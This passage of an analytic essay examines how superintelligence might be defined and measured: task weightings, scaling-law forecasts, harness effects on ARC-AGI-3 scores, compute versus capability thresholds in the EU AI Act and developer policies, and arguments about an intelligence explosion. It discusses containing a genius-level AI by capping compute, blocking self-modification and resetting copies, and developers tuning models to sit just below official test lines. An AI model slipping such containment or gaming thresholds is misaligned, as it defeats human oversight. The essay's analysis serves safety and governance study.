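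Some tasks raise a further problem because part of their value comes from who does them. A grieving man may want comfort from a friend who knew his wife. An AI could write better words than the friend and still not give him what he wants. If the list includes such tasks, no AI can dominate people. A definition can deal with this by having judges assess the words without knowing who wrote them, though it would then cover skill at comforting people and leave out the value of being comforted by a friend.

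### A vague border and a missing one

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that no definitive threshold exists, because any choice of tasks and weights is arbitrary. Their argument shows that the border of superintelligence is vague, but not that there is no border. "Tall" has no exact cutoff either. People can disagree about whether a man of 1.82 metres is tall, but a man of 2.10 metres is tall by anyone's standard.

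We can treat superintelligence the same way. A system is clearly past the line if it outperforms the best humans under every reasonable choice of tasks and weights, clearly short of it if it does so under none, and borderline otherwise. In the four-task table, System A clearly outperforms the best humans, while B and C may be borderline.

The number of borderline cases depends on which choices of weights are reasonable. Suppose errands get some share of the weight and the other three tasks divide the rest equally. System B then falls behind the best humans only when errands get more than about 31%. If nobody would give errands more than 20%, everyone can agree that B is past the line, even if they disagree about the exact weights.

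There would be no line to define if reasonable choices led to opposite answers about every possible system. Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless requires something like this, and System A is a counterexample. Nobody has built a system like A for all the tasks people care about, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel may be right that nobody will. But that is a prediction about technology, and a line can be defined even if no system ever crosses it, just as we know what would count as a building taller than 10 kilometres though none exists.

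A law needs more precision than this because courts must also decide borderline cases. Legislators can provide it by choosing one list of tasks, one human reference group and one rule for combining results, but this gives developers an incentive to train systems to score just below the line on the official tests.

### Human intelligence as a collective achievement

Most of these definitions compare AI with individual people. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that this is a mistake because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. Scientists rely on shared methods, peer review and language, which people have refined over thousands of years. Diverse, well-coordinated groups can also do better than their best member. They write that AI systems process information in isolation and don't cooperate or negotiate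 meaning.

This is a good objection to a threshold that requires a system to beat only the best individual. One brilliant chemist could not design, test and manufacture a vaccine for a whole country, so a system that was better than her at chemistry might not be able to either. The definition from Genewein and colleagues largely meets the objection because it compares AI with large, well-coordinated groups. For each task, the standard is the best that one person or a group of the ideal size could do. The people in the comparison also have the textbooks, institutions and other products of human culture that existed in 2010.

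Some AI systems already work together. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which many AI agents put forward competing hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. Copies of a system can also share what they have learned much faster than people can teach one another.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also hold that real understanding requires a body and lived experience. A definition based on results doesn't settle this, because it doesn't depend on how a system understands anything. If good ethical judgment or sensing the mood of a group requires a body, systems without one should do worse at tasks that depend on those skills and so fail to meet the definition. If they do just as well, they may still lack something that matters, but a capability threshold won't measure it.

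Even tens of thousands of experts are a tiny part of humanity. The bar applies to one problem at a time, while people work on millions at once. A system could outperform the whole field of battery research on batteries, and every other field on its own subject, and still get less done in a year than humanity does. Bostrom reserves "strong superintelligence" for a system vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. Whether a system that meets the lower bar also meets Bostrom's would depend largely on how many copies people could afford to run.

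## What it means that an AI is as intelligent as we make it

"As intelligent as we make it" can mean that an AI's abilities result from what its developers did. It can mean that developers control how intelligent it is, as an architect decides how tall a tower will be. Or it can mean that AI has no natural level of intelligence, so nothing about human or genius level would make progress stop there. The sceptic treats these claims as one, but they support different conclusions.

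### Abilities with a cause

Developers' decisions cause an AI's abilities, just as people's abilities have causes, including genes, schooling and practice. An ability can still be measured when something else caused it. For example, examiners can grade a piano pupil even if a teacher is the reason the pupil plays well.

The cause does matter if the teacher knows which pieces the examiners will ask for and teaches only those, because the grade will then overstate how well the pupil plays other music. AI developers can do the same by training a model on a benchmark's questions. That is a reason to keep the questions secret, but it doesn't mean there is nothing to measure.

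### What developers choose

An architect can write the height of a tower on the plans. An AI developer chooses ingredients instead:

- the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the model's internal parts;
- the training data;
- the amount of computation that goes into training;
- the amount of computation the model may spend on each answer, which limits how long it can reason;
- the tools and other software around the model, which might let it run code or keep notes.

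Developers choose how to build and train an AI, and those choices affect how intelligent it becomes. But they don't set its level of intelligence directly, so they have to test the AI to find out how intelligent it is, just as a gardener who chooses the seed, the soil and the amount of water still has to weigh the tomatoes to know their weight.

OpenAI may have been disappointed with GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". He is judging from outside the company. If he is right, OpenAI spent a great deal on GPT-4.5 and learned only afterwards that it had missed the level the company wanted.

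Developers have more control over which abilities a model is best at, because they can train it more on some tasks than on others, but even this control is limited. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch index in September 2026. On the software engineering version it scored 164, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, although OpenAI presumably wanted it to lead there too.

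### Forecasting abilities before training

A developer who could predict the result of every recipe could pick the one that leads to the level of intelligence they want. Developers' control therefore depends on how well they can forecast.

They are best at forecasting training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The usual scaling law is:

loss = ε + ζ/pⁱ + η/dᵏ

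Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training text, and ε is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Researchers estimate the other constants from smaller models. Suppose ε is 2, the other two terms are 0.5 each, and both exponents are 1/3, so the loss is 3. Multiplying both the parameters and the text by eight halves both terms, and the loss falls to 2.5. Doing the same again lowers it to 2.25. Computation grows in proportion to parameters times text, so each step multiplies it by 64.

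Even loss is predictable only if researchers do careful work first. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. At each size they tried many training settings, such as how much the model changes after each batch of text. When they used the best of only four settings, they could see no law. With 64 they found one that extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 for an accurate law. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings.

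A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, which its loss does not reliably predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, performance fell as models grew, rose and then fell, showed no trend, varied too much to reveal one, or improved suddenly. Sudden improvement is the worst case for anyone watching a threshold, because the smaller models all score near chance and their scores provide no warning.

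Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. On a test of everyday reasoning, one group's models improved smoothly, while the scores of another group's models rose and fell. The two groups had trained their models on some of the same text, but their experiments differed in details such as how many answers the models could choose from.

Researchers at Apple are more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip loss and predict accuracy, Q, directly from training computation, C:

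−log Q = A/Cᵅ

Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right, and each tenfold increase in computation halves the negative logarithm of the fraction it gets right. A model with ten times the computation should then get 71% right, and one with a hundred times should get 84%. Krajewski and colleagues fitted this curve to 12 benchmarks and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Their predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by almost 6 on a set of school mathematics problems.

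Other recent work also finds useful regularities. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that, on the benchmark it studied, forecasts from smaller models were useful when those models used at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a neural network trained to make forecasts had an average error of 2.0% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6% for a standard curve.

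These results are less contradictory than they look. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed, including the ratio of text to parameters, and extrapolated less than tenfold. A developer who does the same can forecast scores on familiar tests well. But companies often change the recipe between models, and a threshold above human level may involve tasks that no earlier model could do, which would leave no rising scores to extrapolate.

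Researchers also disagree about whether loss determines ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which models with nearly identical loss performed substantially differently on tasks. If the first view is right, a developer can tell that two models will have the same abilities without knowing what those abilities are.

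### How much ability a given amount of computation buys

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked at about 7,000 versions of language models. For each amount of training computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

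On four of the six tests, an estimate from one period also fitted the models of the next. In mathematics, the attainable score kept rising, so the same amount of computation produced more ability than before. Zhang and colleagues also found that after only the first stage of training, models were already close to the attainable score on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and following instructions.

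The first stage is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second, post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and work through problems. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how shifting computation from pre-training to post-training could produce a better model with less computation overall. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then improved post-training so much that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

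Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training would be enough. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training computation than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks. These figures are rough because OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used, and the savings vary by benchmark.

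Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates of this fall: a halving about every eight months, about fourfold a year, and about threefold a year. The last comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which used the falling price of running open models rather than the cost of training them. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of threefold to sixfold a year for training.

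*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. Its author tracked the least computation needed to reach each level of capability, using models from 2023 to 2025 and including the effects of post-training. The computation needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold per year, depending on how the author combined the levels. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

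The table takes an ability that requires 10²⁵ operations today and shows how many it would require later at different rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations required after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10²² | 9 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

After two years, the highest estimate implies 400 times less computation than the lowest. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since it may be much easier to match a level that another company has already reached than to reach a new one.

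Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. Genewein and colleagues attribute them largely to many small improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of them to a single change, the switch from an older architecture called the LSTM to the Transformer, and finds that the size of this gain depends on the model's scale. If so, no single yearly rate applies to both large and small developers.

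### One model with two scores

A finished model can still perform at very different levels. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. The software that connects a model to such a task, called a harness, determines what the model remembers and which tools it has.

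ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
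|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Oddly, Astra did worse in the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none.

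OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves. The model had to work out the game again each turn, like a player who keeps losing his memory and has only brief notes to go by. When OpenAI changed the two settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

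ARC Prize considers both of Astra's scores valid measures of different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its own developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both with the Standard harness.

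Suppose a rule applied to any system that scores above 90% on these games. It would cover Astra in one harness but not in the other, even though the model is the same. The rule therefore has to specify whether "system" means the model, the model with a standard harness, or the best combination anyone can assemble.

A standard harness is best for ranking models, but someone worried about what a system could do in the world should look at the best combination of model and harness, because users will look for it and may find it before the developer does. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. The "we" who make an AI as intelligent as it is can therefore include people who had no part in training it.

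### Thresholds in law and in developers' policies

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or reasonably foreseeing that it will. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models above 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training.

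The EU figure is a construction threshold used as a proxy for a capability threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer whose model reaches the figure may argue that it lacks these capabilities, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the figure. The capability level in the definition rises as the best models improve, but the number of operations stays the same until officials change it.

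In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update to the 2023 figure, but the Commission had not committed to one. The rule may soon cover ordinary models as computers get cheaper, while missing some highly capable ones as methods improve.

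Developers use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Models at High need safeguards before release, and models at Critical need them during development too. OpenAI applies the levels separately to areas such as cybersecurity and biology, so a model can reach a level in one area but not in another, and nobody has to combine its abilities into one number.

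Such thresholds don't measure superintelligence, since a system could help a novice make a weapon and still be worse than an expert at most tasks. But the policies do show how a threshold can work without a general scale of intelligence, if it is defined by the specific ability that causes concern.

Each kind of threshold misses cases that the other would catch.

| Case | Training computation | Tested capability |
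|---|---|---|
| An expensive model that turns out badly | Covers it unnecessarily | Leaves it out |
| A cheaper model that better methods have made very capable | May miss it | Covers it |
| An old model in a much better harness | Misses it | Covers it if someone tests it again |
| A capable model that testers use badly | Covers it if it is large enough | Misses it |
| A large model before training starts | Covers it | Has nothing to test |

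The last case is the best argument for counting computation, which a regulator can do from a training plan.

Computation is harder to count than it seems, though. Epoch AI asks what to do when a developer uses a large model to write training material for a small one. Counting the large model's training may put the small model over the threshold, but excluding it may let the developer avoid the rule.

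The fourth case is the main weakness of capability tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that by early 2026 the best AI agents would score 87% at fixing real software faults, but that agents whose developers had made little effort to draw out the model's abilities would score only 54%. A test made with similarly little effort could place a dangerous model well below a threshold.

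Even careful testers may be unable to tell whether a model has passed a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not confirmed this.

Using both kinds of threshold makes sense. A regulator can use computation to decide which models need testing before anyone knows what they can do, and use the test results to decide what happens next. The regulator would also have to test some models that fall below the computation threshold.

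### Whether progress would stop at human level

Lawmakers can set a legal threshold where nothing changes naturally, as they do when they set the age of adulthood at eighteen. The claim that AI has no natural level of intelligence matters for forecasting rather than for setting such a threshold. If nothing special happens at human level, we need some other reason to expect AI to stop improving there.

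Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together. With more computation, AI can think faster, hold more in working memory, run in more copies and share what each copy has learned. Human brains can't expand in these ways. If progress does stop, Genewein and colleagues expect the cause to be diminishing returns or physical limits on computation, and neither depends on the abilities of a human brain.

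The best reason to expect AI progress to pause near human level is that language models learn mostly from what people have written, and a model that only imitates people might not surpass them. Genewein and colleagues answer that models can also learn from practice in simulations and in the real world. Practice made game-playing programs far better than the best human players, because the rules of a game determine who has won.

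In subjects where people have to judge the results, such as legal advice, the quality of those judgments could keep a model near expert level for longer. Progress might then pause near human level for some abilities but not for others. The pause would result from how developers train AI, and a new training method could end it.

### Stopping at a chosen level

Developers can't set a model's level of intelligence in advance, but they might still be able to stop at a chosen level. They can test the model at intervals during training and stop when it gets close to a limit, just as a builder without plans can stop a tower at about 100 metres by measuring it after every floor. This requires good tests and small steps between them, but not a good forecast.

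Companies already limit who can use their models and how. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months over fears of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a staged release that began with a limited set of organizations. A company can also sell a weaker version of its model. TNW reports that OpenAI revised its published score for Sol on the ExploitBench benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't offer to customers.

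These measures show that companies can restrain themselves, but the measures limit access to an ability that already exists. The developer still has the full model, and so does anyone who steals it.

A forum post, *Could you tell me what's wrong with this?*, proposes limiting the ability itself. It suggests using a genius-level AI to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. To keep the AI at that level, the developers would stop it from changing its own code and restrict its computing power. After a few years at most, they would suspend it and start a fresh copy, telling it what the last one had achieved. The author added the time limit because even an AI no more intelligent than Newton could become far more skilled than any person if it worked for 20 years.

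The plan limits inputs such as computing power and time in order to control how intelligent the system becomes. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to match Newton's intelligence, and if efficiency improves as fast as researchers estimate, an amount that was safe one year could support a much more capable system the next. Passing on the results of earlier copies also weakens the time limit, since each copy starts with what the others learned. The restrictions could still make the system safer, as long as nobody relied on them to keep it at exactly genius level.

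A developer that doesn't know the exact level can leave a margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry several times its expected load. If two settings can triple a model's score, the developer could set its limit well below the level it fears. But a wide margin would require the developer to give up useful abilities, and rivals may not leave one.

Competition is the strongest reason to doubt that a company would stop at genius level. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI finds that the best models have only a small lead over open models that run on a personal computer, and expects new abilities to become widely available in less than a year. A company that stopped at genius level would soon have many rivals there, and would lose customers to any that went further. Epoch AI thinks such pressure also shaped GPT-5, because Anthropic's models had been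 consistently better at programming, and training a larger model with the new methods would have taken OpenAI too long.

Bostrom compares AI progress to a train that may not even slow down at "Humanville Station", the point where AI matches human intelligence. Competition helps explain why no single company would slow down on its own. But a law can bind every company in a country, and a treaty can bind rival countries, if governments can agree on a threshold and check who has crossed it. Without such rules, each company can decide only how far to take its own model.

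## How far past the line the first superintelligence would be

If companies keep building better systems, one of them will be the first to pass the threshold for superintelligence, and it will be at least a little past it. How far past depends on how much better each new system is than the last, and on whether its abilities all improve at the same time.

### The size of one step

Suppose the best AI level rises by r points a year and a new best system appears every t years. Each new system is then r × t points better than the one before it. The last system before the crossing was still short of the threshold, so for the first one past it:

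overshoot ≤ r × t

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI models on one scale by their benchmark results, has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If a new best system came out every quarter, the first one past the line would overshoot it by less than 4 points. If progress were ten times as fast with the same release schedule, the overshoot would be under 38 points. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart.

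This calculation assumes a scale on which differences mean something, which is true of index points in the same limited sense as Elo points.

Faster progress doesn't always make the steps bigger. If AI speeds up research tenfold and developers also produce new systems ten times as often, r rises tenfold, t falls tenfold, and the overshoot is still under 4 points. But the next system would arrive in nine days instead of three months. The first superintelligence could therefore be only slightly past the line, and people could still have very little time before a far more capable one arrives.

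The value of t also depends on which systems an observer can see. A company might train four systems in a year for its own use and release only the last, so its researchers would see four small steps while everyone else saw one large one. Ord warns that bigger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

### Waiting for the slowest ability

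Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, so a system meets it only when the slowest of the required abilities gets there. By then the other abilities may have been improving past human level for years. In this invented example, five abilities pass the level of the best human experts at different times, and each then gains one unit a year:

| Ability | Year it passes expert level | Lead in year 3 | Lead in year 6 |
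|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Legal advice | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Designing experiments | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Office errands | 6 | Still behind | 0 |

If the threshold requires all five abilities, the system reaches it in year 6, when it is 6, 5, 4 and 3 units beyond the experts in the other four. Even if the developers released a slightly better system every day, the first one past the line would have nearly the same leads.

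The definition matters more here than the pace of releases, and a stricter one makes the first superintelligence arrive later and more capable. If the definition required only four of the five abilities, the system would cross the line in year 3 with leads of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If it required a lead of two units in all five, as a crude version of "far exceeds", the system would cross in year 8 with leads of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 2.

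For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks when it first qualifies. This should be even truer of the first superintelligence, because the ability that improves most slowly must improve further before the system qualifies.

The example is too simple because it assumes that each ability improves independently of the others. A system that is far ahead at programming could help its developers fix its weakness at errands, so it would cross the line sooner and with smaller leads in its other abilities. Some abilities, such as draughts, also have a ceiling.

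In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that AI might become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and cyberattacks long before it becomes superhuman in general. They think this would give society more time to respond. It would also mean that some of the most dangerous abilities arrive before the system counts as superintelligent.

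### The case for a large jump

Neither calculation explains why progress would speed up. The usual reason is that AI will take over the work of improving AI. The argument for a large jump combines several premises:

1. An AI that is better than people at designing AI can design one better than itself.
2. Each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI.
3. This continues for many generations before it reaches a limit.
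4. Each generation takes little time.
5. The gains extend to all the abilities that superintelligence requires.

Good supplied the first premise in 1965 and wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers saw that this also requires something like the second premise, which he made explicit in 2010. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains start at 10% and halve with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

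Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that an AI improving itself could advance far and quickly. Bostrom treats the rate of progress as the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the AI supplies most of that effort, the effort grows with the AI's ability, so progress speeds up unless the difficulty grows just as quickly. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average and grows if it causes more than one. A small improvement near that point can therefore have an enormous effect.

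Gains can be proportionate only in a quantity with a true zero, such as the amount of research an AI can do in a day. Chalmers's premise may therefore support an explosion of research output rather than of intelligence.

### The case for a gradual passage

Few critics deny that a better designer could build a better AI, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputes that this process would begin suddenly. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at AI research, someone will build a mediocre one, and companies will already be using it as much as they can. The speed-up would then be spread over several generations of AI. It could still be very fast, since Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

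The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the premise of proportionate gains, arguing that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. The 2026 paper *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* lists him among the sceptics who think that arguments for a singularity often rely on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at their historical pace. Defenders of the premise can answer that an AI company could multiply its researchers by 18 far more quickly than the chip industry did, by running more copies of its AI.

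The economist Robin Hanson thinks "intelligence" is too vague a name for whatever is supposed to keep improving itself. He parodied the argument with a theory of "betterness". Whoever discovers this theory uses it to become better at everything, including improving the theory, and is soon better than everyone else in every way. This is implausible because getting better at things takes many separate improvements. The parody works well against the assumption that all abilities will rise together. It works less well against Good's argument, which starts from designing AI, a specific kind of work that people already do and can measure.

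An intelligence explosion could also end before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, though writers who expect one sometimes assume otherwise. Ord lists several ceilings that could stop it sooner, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data.

In Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, Steve Newman argues that each generation of AI will take a long time to develop because AI researchers have to wait for expensive experiments, just as a crane operator can't work faster than the crane. He expects "intermediate superintelligence", the stage at which AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks, to last for years, if not decades. He doesn't know whether a superintelligent AI would be three times as productive as people at AI research or a thousand times. That depends on whether human researchers keep missing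 breakthroughs that the existing data would support or already learn most of what they can from each experiment.

Newman gives one reason to expect sudden jumps in single tasks. A programmer who plans a project badly may need twice as many steps and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. Because such differences multiply, a modest gain in ability can turn an impossible task into an easy one within one generation of models. Newman still expects a gradual transition overall, because different tasks would reach that point at different times. He was writing when GPT-4 was current, and AI has since improved at programming much more than his examples suggest, but his argument about waiting for experiments doesn't depend on which models existed then.

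Better software is also only one source of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips give 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computation by about 11 a year. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast while chips and spending grew as before, effective computation would go through tenfold increases only about five times as often as it does now.

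The last premise, that the gains extend to everything, may be the weakest, because a computer can check whether a new training method is faster but not whether advice is wise. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall or degenerate without feedback that works above human level and across many subjects.

### How long one round of improvement takes

Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". It could be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around itself, months for one that improves how its successor learns from text, and decades for one that designs new chip-making machines.

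In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how growth could become runaway if each generation of computers took less time to develop than the last. Suppose AIs do the research that doubles computer speeds, and then run on the faster computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. After four years there would have been infinitely many doublings.

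Earlier models of an intelligence explosion mostly treat improvement as continuous. Ord shows that if it comes in separate rounds, growth can run away only when the generation time shrinks towards zero, and shrinks quickly enough. How much each round adds matters far less. Two invented companies show what this means for overshoot:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per generation | Always one year | Six months, then half as long each time |
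| Gain per generation | The square of the previous level | Always 1 |
| Levels | 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 … | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 … |
| Does growth run away? | No | Yes, within a year |
| Threshold | 100 | 9.5 |
| First system past it | 1,806 | 10 |

Company A never has runaway growth, because it produces only finitely many generations in any period, but its first system past the line is 18 times as high as the line. Company B has the most extreme growth possible, but its first system past the line exceeds it by only half a point. However, all of Company B's infinitely many later systems would follow in less than nine hours. We could therefore have an intelligence explosion without a large overshoot, or the reverse.

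On a base-10 logarithmic scale, Company A's jump looks much smaller, because the line is at 2 and the first system past it is at about 3.3.

Ord thinks it is very unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time close to zero. The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and he expects the gains from them to run out quickly if nothing else improves. He finds it plausible that progress would first speed up as AI replaces human researchers, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Even without an explosion, a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

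Chan and colleagues identify training as the most important slow process, since a run can take three months or more. That delay rules out runaway growth, but it could also make each step larger. If AI produces ideas ten times as fast and every training run still takes three months, each new model will include far more improvements than the last. Developers can make the steps smaller by repeatedly updating the same model after its main training.

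### What AI companies report about their own research

The best-known figures on AI's role in AI research come from AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

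Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led. The companies also have a reason to look advanced, since they are raising money from investors. The figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. If an AI writes 80% of the code, that may be the 80% that was easiest to write.

Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview puts the figure at about four times. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Cunningham and colleagues say the amounts are hard to interpret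 but the upward trend is clear.

AI also still fails at some of this work. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 can't solve some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared.

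In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction terms, each point gained now leads to about 9/15, or 0.6, of another point. That 0.6 leads to 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points, including the original. On these numbers, AI already amplifies progress considerably, but the reaction dies out. At 15%, each point would lead to another full point. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will cross 15% soon.

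This test doesn't depend on the size of an index point. If Epoch AI doubled every score, each new point would represent half as much progress, so the two percentages would fall to about 7.5 and 4.5, but their ratio would still be 0.6. We can therefore ask whether AI progress will sustain itself without defining a point of intelligence, but we can't ask how large an overshoot would be without defining one.

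The 15% depends on rough inputs. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year when all improvements are counted. With that figure, the same formula would lower the requirement to about 7%, which current AI would already meet. But if research effort grows ninefold a year, which the surge in OpenAI's internal use of AI makes more plausible, the requirement doubles to about 30%. Given this uncertainty, I wouldn't rely on the comparison of 9% with 15% as evidence that nothing is happening yet.

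Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI does all the research. In their analysis, progress speeds up if the returns to research effort are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At that rate, with a new system every quarter, the overshoot would be up to 38 points.

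Limited computing power may well get in the way too. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if experiments need more computing power as models grow, the little data available counts against an explosion from software alone. Nobody knows yet whether they do. Several of the paper's contributors work at OpenAI or Anthropic, so they know the research better but also have a stake in how people see it.

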